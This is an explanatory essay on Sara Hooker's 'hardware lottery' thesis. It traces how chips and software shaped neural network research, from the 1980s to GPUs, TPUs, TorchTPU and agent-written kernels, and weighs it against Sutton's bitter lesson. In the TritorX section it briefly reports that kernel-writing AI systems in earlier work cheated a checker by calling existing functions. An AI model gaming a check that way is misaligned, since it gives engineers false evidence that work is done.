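# The Hardware Lottery: Sara Hooker's Account of Why AI Research Ideas Win

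## What is the hardware lottery, and did it hold back neural networks?

The hardware lottery is when a research idea succeeds because it suits the computers and programming tools of its day, not because it is better than its rivals. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google's machine learning group, Google Brain, introduced the term in *The Hardware Lottery*, an essay that is part history of computing and part position paper. She posted it as a preprint in September 2020, and a revised version appeared in 2021 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. Her main example is the neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI systems. It has many layers of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but the field as a whole adopted them only after 2012.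 Hooker attributes the delay largely to unsuitable chips.

A chip could matter so much because of what a neural network computes. To produce each output, a layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight and adds up the products. Doing this for a whole batch of examples is matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers into a third. In symbols, y_jk = Σ_i w_ji · x_ik, where x_ik is the i-th input of example k, w_ji is a weight, and y_jk is the j-th output for that example. For 100 examples, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs computes 100,000 of these sums, which takes 100 million multiplications. None of the sums depends on any other, so a machine with enough arithmetic units could work on all of them at once.

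A CPU, the general-purpose processor in every computer, can follow almost any sequence of instructions, but it performs few operations at a time and fetches numbers from memory through a narrow channel. Manufacturers first made GPUs for graphics, which require running the same simple operation on many pixels. A GPU gives up flexibility for many arithmetic units that work in parallel. Programmers use those units through kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a particular chip, and a poorly written kernel can leave most of the chip idle.

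### The argument

Hooker starts from the Anna Karenina principle, which holds that success requires many conditions at once and that the lack of any one is enough for failure. A sound algorithm may still fail because no machine can practically run it. Her early example is Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable computer, the analytical engine, in 1837. Nobody built it, partly because Babbage could not get parts made precisely enough. According to Hooker, engineers had to rediscover its main principles a century later, when electronics made it possible to put them into practice.

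Hooker thinks AI researchers paid little attention to this dependence because general-purpose chips improved cheaply for so long. In a 1965 article, Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. (Hooker's text dates the article to 1969, though her citation has the right year.) The prediction held for decades, and by her figures processor performance rose about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010. A specialised chip was a bad bet because the next ordinary processor could soon overtake it. AI researchers could not influence chip design, so they sensibly treated hardware as fixed and worked around it. In her view, this favoured ideas that ran well on CPUs and made those that ran badly look like bad ideas, though few people noticed the effect.

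Hooker makes two claims without distinguishing them. One is that poor fit with the available hardware delays the success of a good idea. The other, stronger claim is that good fit lets a worse idea beat a better one. Her definition of the lottery is closer to the stronger claim, but most of her examples, including Babbage, are of delay.

Both claims depend on what "better" means, which is complicated because every researcher has a finite budget. Suppose an idea reaches performance P(C) after C useful operations, and a dollar buys e useful operations for that idea on the machines now on sale. A researcher with a budget of B dollars observes only P(e × B). If an idea loses today because its e is low but would win once chips or budgets improve, hardware has delayed it. A wrong winner is an idea with a high e that would lose to its rival if both were given the same number of useful operations,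 however large or small. The difference doesn't matter to an engineer with a product to ship, who needs the idea with the higher P(e × B). Hooker's complaint matters more over the long term, when companies and governments could raise e for a neglected idea by building different chips. She concedes that it is hard to tell how an idea would have performed on hardware that does not exist.

### The lost decades

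Hardware limits affected neural networks before the modern methods existed. Yann LeCun, who developed some of the first successful networks for reading images, recounts this history in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019). Until the 1980s, researchers mostly used artificial neurons that were either on or off, because these need only additions, and multiplication was too slow. The standard training method, backpropagation, needs neurons that respond smoothly. LeCun thinks these became practical only when workstations approached a million multiply-and-add operations per second, and that this is one reason backpropagation did not catch on until the late 1980s. If so, slow arithmetic kept researchers from thinking of the idea as well as from testing it.

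Backpropagation works out how much each weight in the last layer contributed to the error, adjusts those weights, and then repeats this layer by layer towards the input. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* points out that Geoffrey Hinton's group made it famous in the 1980s but did not discover it. Hooker traces it to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 researchers had combined it with the convolutional network, a design that looks for the same small patterns all over an image.

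*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) reported a neural network with a 1% error rate on postal digits when it rejected about 9% of them. LeCun recalls that by the late 1990s a descendant of this network was reading between 10% and 20% of all bank cheques in the United States. Hooker's phrase for the period, "lost decades", therefore describes the research community better than the technology, because most machine learning researchers had moved on from neural networks by the mid-1990s. Their workstations typically managed about 10 million operations per second, and training even a simple character reader could take weeks.

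Hooker blames the failure of special-purpose machines in these years on their cost and the lack of shared software. In the 2020 version she adds that most of those used, including the Connection Machine and the Ring Array Processor, favoured logic programming, which suited neural networks badly. She is wrong about the Ring Array Processor, whose builders intended it for neural networks from the start, and the 2021 version omits the passage. Danny Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine, also gives a different account in the Web of Stories interview *Proving Amdahl's Law wrong*. He says that people did use the machine for neural networks and that its architecture was right, but that it was "thousands of times too slow".

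There was plenty of hardware suited to neural networks. In the blog Computer Architecture Today, Reetuparna Das lists neural network chips and machines from Intel, IBM, Siemens, Philips, Texas Instruments and many others. One Swiss machine, MANTRA I, arranged its processing units in a grid of up to 40 by 40 to perform matrix operations, much as some of today's accelerators do. At Bell Labs, LeCun's colleagues built a chip called ANNA specifically for convolutional networks. It ran a digit reader about 500 times faster than the best workstations of the time, with comparable accuracy. ANNA came close to commercial use, but the company dropped it in favour of software on more ordinary signal-processing chips. Two years later, reprogrammable chips matched its speed.

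A project at the University of California, Berkeley is even harder to explain by hardware alone. *Construction of a Connectionist Network Supercomputer* (1997) describes five years of work on a processor for neural networks, along with an operating system and training software. The engineers saw early on that accelerating only the network would limit the gains. If the network takes up a fraction f of the running time, the whole program can never run more than 1/(1 − f) times faster, so at 80% the limit is a factor of five. They therefore built a more flexible machine, which several vendors adopted, and distributed more than 50 systems to researchers. They also trained speech recognisers that used significantly fewer parameters than conventional ones. But even with suitable hardware, working software and expert users, the recognisers only matched conventional ones in accuracy. Perhaps the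 networks, at roughly 1 to 10 million weights, were still too small.

### Graphics chips

The video game market paid for the development of the GPU, the chip that changed matters. Several groups tried running neural networks on GPUs in the 2000s. Raina (2009) reported in *Large-Scale Deep Unsupervised Learning Using Graphics Processors* that training ran up to 55 times faster on a GPU than on a dual-core CPU, which cut one job from several weeks to about a day. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, in Hinton's laboratory, used GPUs to train a large convolutional network that won the ImageNet contest in recognising objects from 1,000 categories. The error rate fell from 25% to 16%. The team released its code, and according to LeCun, almost everyone in computer vision was using convolutional networks within two years.

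Hooker illustrates the jump in efficiency with two experiments. In the earlier one, Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabeled images from YouTube (*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, 2011). Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores in total. Some of the network's neurons learned to respond selectively to human faces, and others to cats. Hooker writes that a year after the conference version, another group did the same with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

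Those figures are too low. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) needed three servers to repeat the experiment, each with two quad-core processors and four GPUs. The right comparison is 16,000 CPU cores against 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs, which is still striking. The Register (2013), relying on *Wired*, put the cost of Google's equipment at about $1 million and that of the GPU system at about $20,000.

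Coates and colleagues reached that ratio only after changing their network to suit the chip. Their first kernel for the network's central operation ran at 300 billion operations per second, on chips capable of more than a trillion. It was slow because each neuron took input from its own small patch of the image, so the weight matrix was mostly zeros. They then grouped the neurons into blocks that shared a patch, which turned the work into many small, dense matrix multiplications and raised the operation's speed to 885 billion per second.

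The same two experiments also show that training large neural networks on CPUs was expensive but not impossible. Hooker writes that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with multiple layers on CPUs, but Le and colleagues trained nine layers on them, and the 1989 digit reader had several. Hooker's own figures give a rough estimate of how long CPUs would have taken to match GPUs. If CPUs improved a thousandfold in thirty years, they improved tenfold per decade, so a 55-fold improvement would take about 17 years. That is an upper estimate, since 55 was the best case, and anyone with Google's budget could avoid the wait by spending about fifty times more.

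### The software lottery

Hooker extends the argument to programming tools, where the effect is called the software lottery. Until the mid-1990s, AI students had to learn LISP or Prolog, which were well suited to the logical rules that largely made up symbolic AI, the dominant approach from the 1960s to the mid-1980s. People building neural networks mostly wrote low-level code from scratch until Matlab offered a toolbox in the early 1990s and libraries such as Torch followed in the 2000s.

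The part of the argument about programming languages is weak. LeCun and Léon Bottou began writing a neural network simulator in 1987 with their own dialect of LISP as its front end, and the 1989 digit reader ran on it. It is also unclear whether LISP steered researchers toward symbolic AI or the reverse, since John McCarthy created the language for symbolic AI research. The part about shared tools is much stronger. LeCun's simulator stayed inside AT&T until 2002, and LeCun says few people were interested by then. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, a 2003 Microsoft paper by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, also attributes the unpopularity of convolutional networks among engineers to the difficulty of programming them.

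### Data, methods and fashion

LeCun gives slow computers as only one of several reasons neural networks declined in the 1990s. The others were that large labelled datasets were affordable for only a few tasks, that writing simulators took a lot of work, and that institutions were reluctant to release code. He credits the revival to better methods, larger datasets, cheap GPUs and open-source libraries. LeCun is an interested party, but he had both fast chips and neural networks in the 1990s and saw the field lose interest anyway.

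A 2022 experiment partly separates these causes. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 digit network with modern software. Training took about 90 seconds on a laptop's CPU, some 3,000 times faster than the three days it originally took on a Sun workstation. The original images no longer exist, so Karpathy used a later collection of digits, shrunk to the same size. The copy misread 4.09% of the test digits, compared with 5.00% in the original paper. Karpathy then added newer techniques one after another, keeping the 7,291 training images and essentially the same small network.

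| Change, on top of those above it | Test error |
|---|---|
| Network rebuilt as in 1989 | 4.09% |
| Modern formula for scoring errors in training | 4.38% |
| Modern rule for adjusting the weights (AdamW) | 3.59% |
| Extra training images, made by shifting the originals by up to a pixel | 2.19% |
| Random silencing of some neurons in training (dropout), and a simpler neuron (ReLU) | 1.59% |

Better methods thus removed about 60% of the errors. Training on about seven times as many images, without the new methods, lowered the error rate to 2.74%, and combining the two lowered it to 1.25%. The full set of new methods nearly quadrupled the training time, which on the 1989 workstation would have meant almost twelve days instead of three, an inconvenient but feasible wait. For this task, LeCun's group therefore lacked knowledge and labelled digits more than computing power in 1989. Karpathy also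 tried a modern GPU, but the unmodified program ran more slowly on it than on the laptop, most likely because the network was so small and handled one image at a time. Such a GPU would have done little for the networks people were training in 1989, because its advantage appears with large networks and large batches. Karpathy concluded that further progress in 1989 would soon have required a bigger computer.

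But the speed of hardware also affects how quickly researchers can find better methods. At three days per run, a researcher with one workstation can try about 120 variations in a year. On the laptop, those runs take three hours. Researchers might have found some of the techniques in the table sooner if testing had been faster. Le and colleagues suspected that researchers across the field had shrunk their networks and datasets until training took a practical amount of time, and that this had undermined the learning they were looking for.

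Neural networks were also out of fashion, which is harder to blame on hardware. Simard and colleagues recall that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, noted that the words "neural networks" in a paper's title correlated negatively with acceptance, while mentions of support vector machines, a rival method with a cleaner mathematical theory, correlated positively. Yet on MNIST, the standard test of digit reading, the convolutional network of Simard and colleagues had an error rate of 0.4%, against 0.6% for the best support vector machine in their comparison. The choice of test can also favour some methods over others. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked some 55 models on every possible selection of four tasks from a suite of eight language tasks. Six different models came first, depending on the selection.

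### Delay or wrong winner

This is good evidence for a modest form of the delay claim. Neural networks needed far more computation than researchers had in the 1990s, GPUs supplied it sooner and more cheaply than CPUs would have, and researchers changed their minds soon afterwards. It is poor evidence for how much of the delay hardware caused. Hooker writes that the gap was due "in large part" to incompatible hardware, but by her own Anna Karenina principle the lack of data, methods or shared code would each have been enough to cause failure, and there is no way to divide a failure among several sufficient causes. "Incompatible" is also slightly inaccurate for the 1990s, when compatible chips existed but were too small, too rigid or too hard to program. A result from Coates and colleagues also suggests that more computation was not always enough. When they used their cheap cluster to train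 a network of 11 billion parameters, its best neuron for detecting faces scored 86.5%, slightly below the 88.2% from their smaller network, and they said that new algorithms might be necessary.

The history of neural networks offers very little support for the claim that hardware can make a worse idea win. The closest case is the popularity of support vector machines for document reading around 2000, but they ran on the same ordinary computers as neural networks, so hardware cannot have decided the outcome. Symbolic AI dominated for a long time on machines that suited it, but it may simply have been the best use of the machines available. And because neural networks eventually won, their history cannot include a better idea that hardware permanently shut out. Hooker suspects that such cases may exist now, with neural networks as the beneficiary. To establish one, somebody would have to find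 an idea that beats neural networks at equal useful computation but still loses to them on the chips people can buy.

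## What does it cost today to pursue an idea that does not fit the hardware?

Most of the computing in AI research now runs on accelerators, chips specialised for one kind of computation, in this case matrix multiplication. Recent GPUs contain units dedicated to it, and Google designed its own accelerator, the TPU, around it. A researcher whose idea needs another kind of computation may get only a small part of the speed they paid for.

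Moving a number to the arithmetic units takes much longer than using it. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, because each of the n² results is a sum of n products. The chip moves only 3n² numbers, two matrices in and one out. That makes 2n/3 operations per number moved, or about 2,700 when n is 4,096. Adding the same two matrices also moves 3n² numbers but takes only n² operations, or one for every three numbers moved, however large the matrices are.

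Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and its memory can move 10¹² numbers a second, roughly the proportions of a recent data-centre GPU. To run at full speed, the chip must perform 1,000 operations for each number moved. The large multiplication easily exceeds that. The addition runs at about 0.03% of peak speed, and a programmer can speed it up only by merging it with neighbouring steps, so that the numbers are already on the chip.

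A program's utilisation is the share of peak speed it achieves, and a difference in utilisation can outweigh a large advantage in method. For example, two hypothetical methods might reach the same performance on this chip. Each method's running time is its number of operations divided by the product of its utilisation and the chip's peak speed.

| | Operations needed | Utilisation | Time on one chip |
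|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 10²¹ | 40% | 29 days |
| Method B | 10²⁰ | 1% | 116 days |

Method B needs a tenth of the arithmetic that method A does but takes four times as long. It would match A's time at 4% utilisation. The 40% utilisation for A is realistic, since Google reports up to 52% when training Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on its TPUs, according to a Chinese news article, 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026). B is the better idea when both methods get the same number of useful operations, but its inventor would have trouble finding that out. A small trial shows only that B is slow, and a trial large enough to reveal its advantage costs four times as much as A's.

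### Missing kernels

Low utilisation can come from the chip's design, as with matrix addition, or from the lack of a good kernel. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google argued that the lack of good kernels was holding back research. Engineers were getting better at speeding up a few established operations, which made unfamiliar ones harder to try.

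Their main example was the capsule network, an image-recognition design that Hinton and two colleagues published in 2017. Its units pass on small vectors or matrices instead of the single numbers used in an ordinary network, so each multiplication in a convolution becomes a small matrix multiplication. Accelerators are best at matrix multiplication, and capsule networks consist largely of it, but in many tiny pieces arranged in a way that the standard kernels did not support.

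According to Adrian Colyer's summary of *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, the capsule operation ran reasonably well on CPUs but not on GPUs and TPUs. Barham and Isard tried compilers that search automatically for a fast kernel. These could handle only small fragments of code, and on an ordinary test convolution, the result was still eight times too slow after an hour's search. In one case a compiler needed only about 17 minutes to beat a hand-written GPU kernel, but a full model may contain many kernels. The fastest and easiest solution was to rebuild the capsule operation from functions in the standard libraries, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than the calculation required.

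Barham and Isard also describe why the problem persists. They wanted to label the dimensions of a table of numbers by name, such as "height", but existing libraries identified them only by position. The feature was painful to build because the existing kernels required data in fixed layouts. Nobody had much reason to write more flexible kernels, because every popular library was designed around the inflexible ones.

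Capsule networks are a good example of how poor hardware fit hinders research, but it is doubtful that they were a better idea than convolutional networks. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) compared the two designs component by component and rejected the widespread belief among supporters that capsules were more robust. Hardware may have delayed a fair test of capsules without changing the result.

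### Moving PyTorch to another chip

In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) tested how well functions from three libraries for building neural networks run on different hardware. The libraries were PyTorch, originally from Meta, and Google's TensorFlow and JAX. Hooker was one of the researchers, so she was partly testing her own thesis. The team ranked every function in each library by how often programmers used it in a large collection of public code. They took the 20 most-used functions and five random ones from each tenth of the ranking, which left 63 to 65 per library after exclusions. They then ran the libraries' own tests for these functions on a T4 GPU and a v3-8 TPU.

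| Library | Failed partly on GPU | Failed wholly on GPU | Failed partly on TPU | Failed wholly on TPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 8% | 14% | 15% | 14% |
| PyTorch | 3% | 5% | 27% | 17% |
| JAX | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

On the TPU, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed at least partly. The 20 most-used functions did no better, with a failure rate of 46%. Mince and colleagues could compare speeds for 43 PyTorch functions. All 43 were slower on the TPU, and 35 (81.4%) were more than ten times slower.

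These slowdowns probably overstate how much the hardware would slow a working researcher. The function that sorts a list took 948 milliseconds on the TPU and 0.16 on the GPU, about 6,000 times as long. Two-dimensional convolution, a much heavier calculation, took only 1.5 times as long. This pattern suggests fixed overhead, and Mince and colleagues name two likely sources: copying data between the CPU and the TPU, and recompiling a kernel whenever the shape of its input changes. In a training run that repeats the same steps for weeks, some of this overhead can become a very small share of the total time. Mince and colleagues also caution that their short tests differ from ordinary training.

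The JAX results suggest that the chip was not the main obstacle. Google developed JAX with TPUs in mind, and 97% of the sampled JAX functions passed on the same TPU. Of the 61 that the team could time, 56 ran faster on it than on the GPU. So the study is mainly evidence for the software lottery, and software can improve without a new chip.

PyTorch's support for chips other than Nvidia's has improved a great deal. Simpson concedes in *Introducing TorchTPU* (2026) that Google's first link between PyTorch and the TPU, which dates from 2020, was slow to compile, required changes to users' code and did not support PyTorch's normal way of running each operation immediately. Google and Meta began work on a replacement, TorchTPU, in mid-2025 and released the code on 20 October 2026. It supports about 450 basic operations, and the developers report that the 5,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging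 Face, a website for sharing models, run on it without modification. In principle, a user only has to replace the word "cuda", which selects an Nvidia GPU, with "tpu". According to EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026), Amazon opened a public test version of TorchNeuron, which serves its own Trainium chips, at about the same time.

The 44% figure is therefore out of date for PyTorch on TPUs, though the 5,000 models are a different kind of test. Mince and colleagues sampled single functions because testing popular models would overlook unusual research. A researcher with an established model can now change chips easily, but one whose idea needs an unsupported operation still has to write a kernel in one of the two specialised languages TorchTPU accepts.

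A model that runs on a chip may still run slowly. Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *TorchTPU*, give an example from attention, the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to the others. Attention splits its work among several "heads", and many models set the size of each head at 64 numbers. Current TPUs multiply matrices most efficiently at sizes of 128 or 256, so users may have to redesign the model to get full speed. Even a routine choice of dimension can suit one company's chip better than another's.

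### AI agents as kernel writers

If missing software is the main obstacle, AI agents may be able to write it. This is the best reply to Barham and Isard, who assumed that writing kernels requires scarce human experts. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes TritorX, a system built to write kernels for MTIA, Meta's own accelerator. MTIA had to support hundreds of PyTorch operators before researchers could use it freely.

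TritorX gives a language model an operator's official description and three worked examples, and the model writes a kernel. An automatic checker rejects invalid code and kernels that cheat by calling an existing function, as some did in earlier systems. TritorX then compiles the kernel, runs it on the chip and compares the output with a CPU's. Any error goes back to the model so it can try again, with up to 15 model calls in each of three attempts. Using 200 chips, the team completed 95% of a run in two hours.

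The kernels for 481 of 568 operators, or 84.7%, passed all their tests, more than 20,000 in total. That figure combines many runs, but a standard single run with the better of two models reached 72%. Both were open models from 2025, and current ones write considerably better code, so a similar system would probably do better now. In a comparison by category, the better model succeeded on 96% of the operators that rearrange data but only 71% of those specific to deep learning. The 568 operators exclude Fourier transforms because MTIA does not support complex numbers. Programmers can imitate complex numbers with pairs of ordinary ones, but this is slower.

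Hammond and colleagues left speed out of the project's scope. A correct kernel can still be slow, for example if it fetches the same number from memory a hundred times. The first GPU kernel that Coates and colleagues wrote was correct but ran at about a third of the speed they later reached. In the illustration above, method B already has correct kernels but loses because they run at 1% utilisation.

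Agents may well close part of that gap, because a timer can score a kernel's speed automatically, just as a test can check its output. Hammond and colleagues note that other groups have already used agents to try to speed up small sets of important kernels. An agent that raised method B's utilisation from 1% to 5% would make B the winner without changing the idea or the chip. But an agent cannot write a kernel that runs faster than the chip's memory allows. If B's operations resemble matrix addition and nobody can merge them with steps that do more computation, only a different chip will help.

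Developing a different chip is a much larger commitment. In her essay, Hooker estimated that it costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. The software then has to catch up. Even Google, which had strong commercial reasons to hurry, took six years to get from first linking PyTorch to its chips to TorchTPU. Agents could shorten the software work, though the chip would take just as long to develop and most of the expense would remain. Hammond and colleagues also ran TritorX on a simulator of a future MTIA chip, and in a single run it produced correct kernels for 73% of the operators. Engineers could therefore have much of the software ready when a chip arrives, and could correct flaws in the design before manufacturing it.

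### Transformers and the next generation of chips

Anyone investing that much needs customers, and most customers want to run Transformers, the neural network design behind most current language models. A Transformer represents a text as a list of vectors, one for each word or part of a word. Each layer multiplies the whole list by large matrices of weights, and attention compares the vectors through further matrix multiplications. During training, the chip can process every position in the text at once, which is close to ideal for a GPU. Generating text suits a GPU less well, because the model produces one word or part of a word at a time and memory speed becomes the limit.

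This creates a feedback loop. Transformers spread partly because they train efficiently on GPUs, chip designers then optimise for Transformers because they are the main workload, and any rival design has to compete on the resulting chips. In the essay *The Giant Hippocampus*, independent researcher Seol (2026) goes further and claims that GPU economics made the Transformer "the path of least resistance rather than the principled choice". Seol's evidence is mostly an analogy with the brain, whose regions differ in structure, and it offers little support for any claim about which design would win at equal computation. The loop may be real even if the Transformer is also the best design available.

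Extropic, a company developing an unusual kind of chip, offers a recent example of the commercial pressure. Its Z1 chip consists of circuits that switch randomly between two states, each linked to others by 16 adjustable connections. This hardware suits models that work by random sampling, and Extropic had concentrated on those. In September 2026, however, the company introduced a family of Transformer-like models for the chip in *Z1T* (2026). It turned to Transformers because they account for so much of the current demand for computing and energy, though it still expects its hardware to lead eventually to new kinds of models.

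The adaptation required large changes. Each output of a layer depends on only four inputs instead of all of them. The weights have only 4 bits of precision, and a modified form of attention uses mostly local connections. Z1's random states have to be averaged to give ordinary numbers, and a conventional reprogrammable chip handles the operations it cannot.

Extropic claims more than 100 times the energy efficiency of GPUs. The company bases this figure on its own estimates for generating text, compared with an Nvidia H100, and calls the work preliminary. The energy saving is useful only if the sparse model performs as well as the dense one it would replace. Extropic reports that its sparse models improve predictably with scale, much as ordinary Transformers do, but they could still perform worse than Transformers of the same size.

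Extropic's choice supports part of the feedback argument, since even a company with radically different hardware felt it had to start from the dominant design, the Transformer. The choice also suggests a way out of the loop, because a chip that earns money from a modified Transformer could later run a less familiar model. Extropic describes its current model as a first step away from mainstream Transformers.

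### GPU access and successful papers

Two recent studies relate researchers' access to GPUs to the success of their papers, which is at most an indirect measure of the hardware lottery. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 5,889 papers on foundation models, large models that serve as a base for many applications. Eight leading conferences had accepted the papers between 2022 and 2024. Greater access to GPUs was associated with higher acceptance rates and more citations. Citations were more closely related to total computing speed than to the number of GPUs. The typical accepted paper used only four GPUs, but few papers reported their hardware, so the team also surveyed 229 authors. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that reputation, professional networks and other institutional resources probably explain some of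 the relationship.

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, found a weaker link between computing power and citations in a larger collection, 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. They could calculate GPU capability for the 5,360 papers that gave both the type and number of GPUs. From 2020 to 2023, the best-equipped fifth of these papers had 84% to 90% of the total capability but received 27% to 32% of the citations. After adjustment for factors such as topic and year, papers with ten times the GPU capability ranked about 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. Adding capability to the statistical model increased the share of variation in citation ranking that it explained by less than half a percentage point.

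We can learn little about the hardware lottery from either result, because both teams measured how much hardware researchers had, not how well their ideas suited it. Chen and colleagues multiplied the number of GPUs by their peak speed and left out utilisation, so teams running methods A and B on the same chips would get identical scores. In the earlier terms, both studies compare budgets, B, and leave out e, the useful operations that a dollar buys. They also rely almost entirely on accepted papers, and a researcher who gives up on an idea because it runs forty times too slowly usually has no paper to submit.

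## Does the hardware lottery contradict the bitter lesson?

A researcher whose idea runs forty times too slowly could wait, since computing has been getting cheaper for decades. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward), made the best-known case for relying on this trend. He argued that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, and by a large margin. If that holds for every good idea, poor hardware fit can only delay an idea's success.

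### Sutton's argument

Sutton argues that the price of computation falls exponentially, but most AI researchers have worked as if the amount available to them were fixed. Under that assumption, building in human knowledge of the task is one of the few ways to improve a program, and at first it always helps. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available, and the built-in knowledge tends to make a program too complicated to benefit from the extra computation.

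Sutton's evidence comes from four fields. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching huge numbers of possible continuations, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same path twenty years later, with programs that also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, statistical methods that did more computation beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and standard shapes, but modern networks build in little more than convolution and a few related assumptions. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two techniques that seem to scale without limit.

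The chess example is less clear-cut than Sutton suggests. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, points out that Kasparov's opponent, Deep Blue, judged positions by roughly 8,000 features, many of them from chess experts. One concerned rooks behind a pawn that could capture another pawn, and Deep Blue's builders considered it critical in the second game of the match. Nielsen guesses that a program that learned purely from self-play would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He also objects that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, which gives researchers little guidance on what to work on now.

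### One resource or many

Hooker and Sutton agree that computation has mattered more than researchers' insight. Both use the example of neural networks, which looked unpromising until enough computation arrived. Hooker cites Sutton only once in her 2020 essay, when discussing the open debate about how much future algorithms will differ from deep neural networks. She accepts that specialised hardware is a sensible bet for anyone who expects breakthroughs to come from giving those networks more data and computation.

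Sutton treats computation as a single resource that gets cheaper for everyone, while Hooker thinks each machine makes some computations cheap and others expensive. In the earlier notation, e, the number of useful operations a dollar buys, is the same for every idea in Sutton's account but differs from idea to idea in Hooker's.

Sutton's simplification was reasonable while most progress came from CPUs, because a faster CPU sped up almost every program. It works less well now that more of the gains come from specialised chips. Nielsen expected computation per dollar to improve by another factor of a million or more over the next few decades, partly from better-adapted dedicated hardware. Gains from dedicated hardware only help methods that suit it.

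In Sutton's first example, Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, search won partly because a company was willing to build chips for it. Sutton mentions that the program used "special hardware and software", and according to Nielsen, its custom chips helped it evaluate about 200 million positions per second. Hooker says special-purpose machines usually fail, but chess was an exception because the prestige of beating a human champion attracted corporate sponsors.

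The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery are mostly compatible. The bitter lesson compares methods that can use more computation with methods that can't. The hardware lottery can also apply when both methods scale, as with two kinds of neural network, and Sutton's essay offers no way to predict which of those will win. The two theses conflict when one method scales better than its rival but fits the hardware worse.

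### Did deep learning win fairly?

Two Google DeepMind employees, Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg (2025), set out both sides of this dispute in *All in on MatMul?*, a post on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects. They first present the case that deep learning "won fair and square" and that the lottery is effectively over. On this view, neural networks have scaled very well, as a winner should according to the bitter lesson. Concentrating on one kind of chip also lets improvements accumulate, and ideas compete on more equal terms when everyone uses the same hardware.

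The opposing view is that this dominance "could be the biggest lottery effect of all". Researchers already convert many kinds of problems into chains of matrix multiplications to use the available chips, although nobody has shown that every aspect of intelligence can be expressed that way. The feedback loop that favours Transformers also leaves alternative chips with few users and little software, and researchers might not notice the problem until they badly needed a different kind of machine.

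Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg support the second case with k-d trees, a method for quickly finding similar items in a large collection. They credit k-d trees with a speedup comparable to the 30,000-fold improvement in hardware between the 1980s and 2020. The example shows how much an algorithm can speed up a task, but k-d trees solve a narrow problem, and their success isn't evidence that a similar speedup is possible for language models.

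The Transformer was a better design than the LSTM, the network used in many earlier language models, even apart from its better fit with GPUs. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time and therefore makes poor use of a GPU. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that an LSTM also needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. These figures count operations instead of hours, so the difference in GPU use can't explain them. The Transformer may not be better than designs that nobody has tested at scale.

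Sutton himself doubts that large language models will last. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how they relate to the bitter lesson. Sutton said they clearly use massive computation but also put in lots of human knowledge, because they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

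The hardware lottery could delay Sutton's preferred successor, a system that learns continually from a stream of sensations, actions and rewards. Much like Karpathy's digit network, a system that adjusts its weights after every event gives a GPU little work to do in parallel. Running many copies at once would help, but the system would no longer learn from a single stream.

### Hooker's later criticism

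Hooker has since challenged the bitter lesson directly in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which criticises laws that single out AI models by the amount of compute used in training. She grants that scaling has produced persuasive gains. Scaling also suits companies, since proposing a bigger model is less risky than proposing a new technique. But she says the bitter lesson cannot explain why Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, performs worse than a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

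These examples show that bigger models aren't always better, but Sutton's claim was about computation, and parameter count is only one part of that. Training a small model on a lot of text can take a lot of compute. Several of the techniques Hooker credits also use compute elsewhere, for example by having a large model write training data for a small one, or by generating several answers and choosing the best. She makes this point herself when she argues that training compute is a poor measure of what a model can do.

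Hooker's argument about architecture is a stronger objection. She writes that a new architecture can change the relationship between compute and performance, and that the current one limits what scaling can achieve. If so, the choice of architecture matters as much as the amount of compute, and hardware influences that choice.

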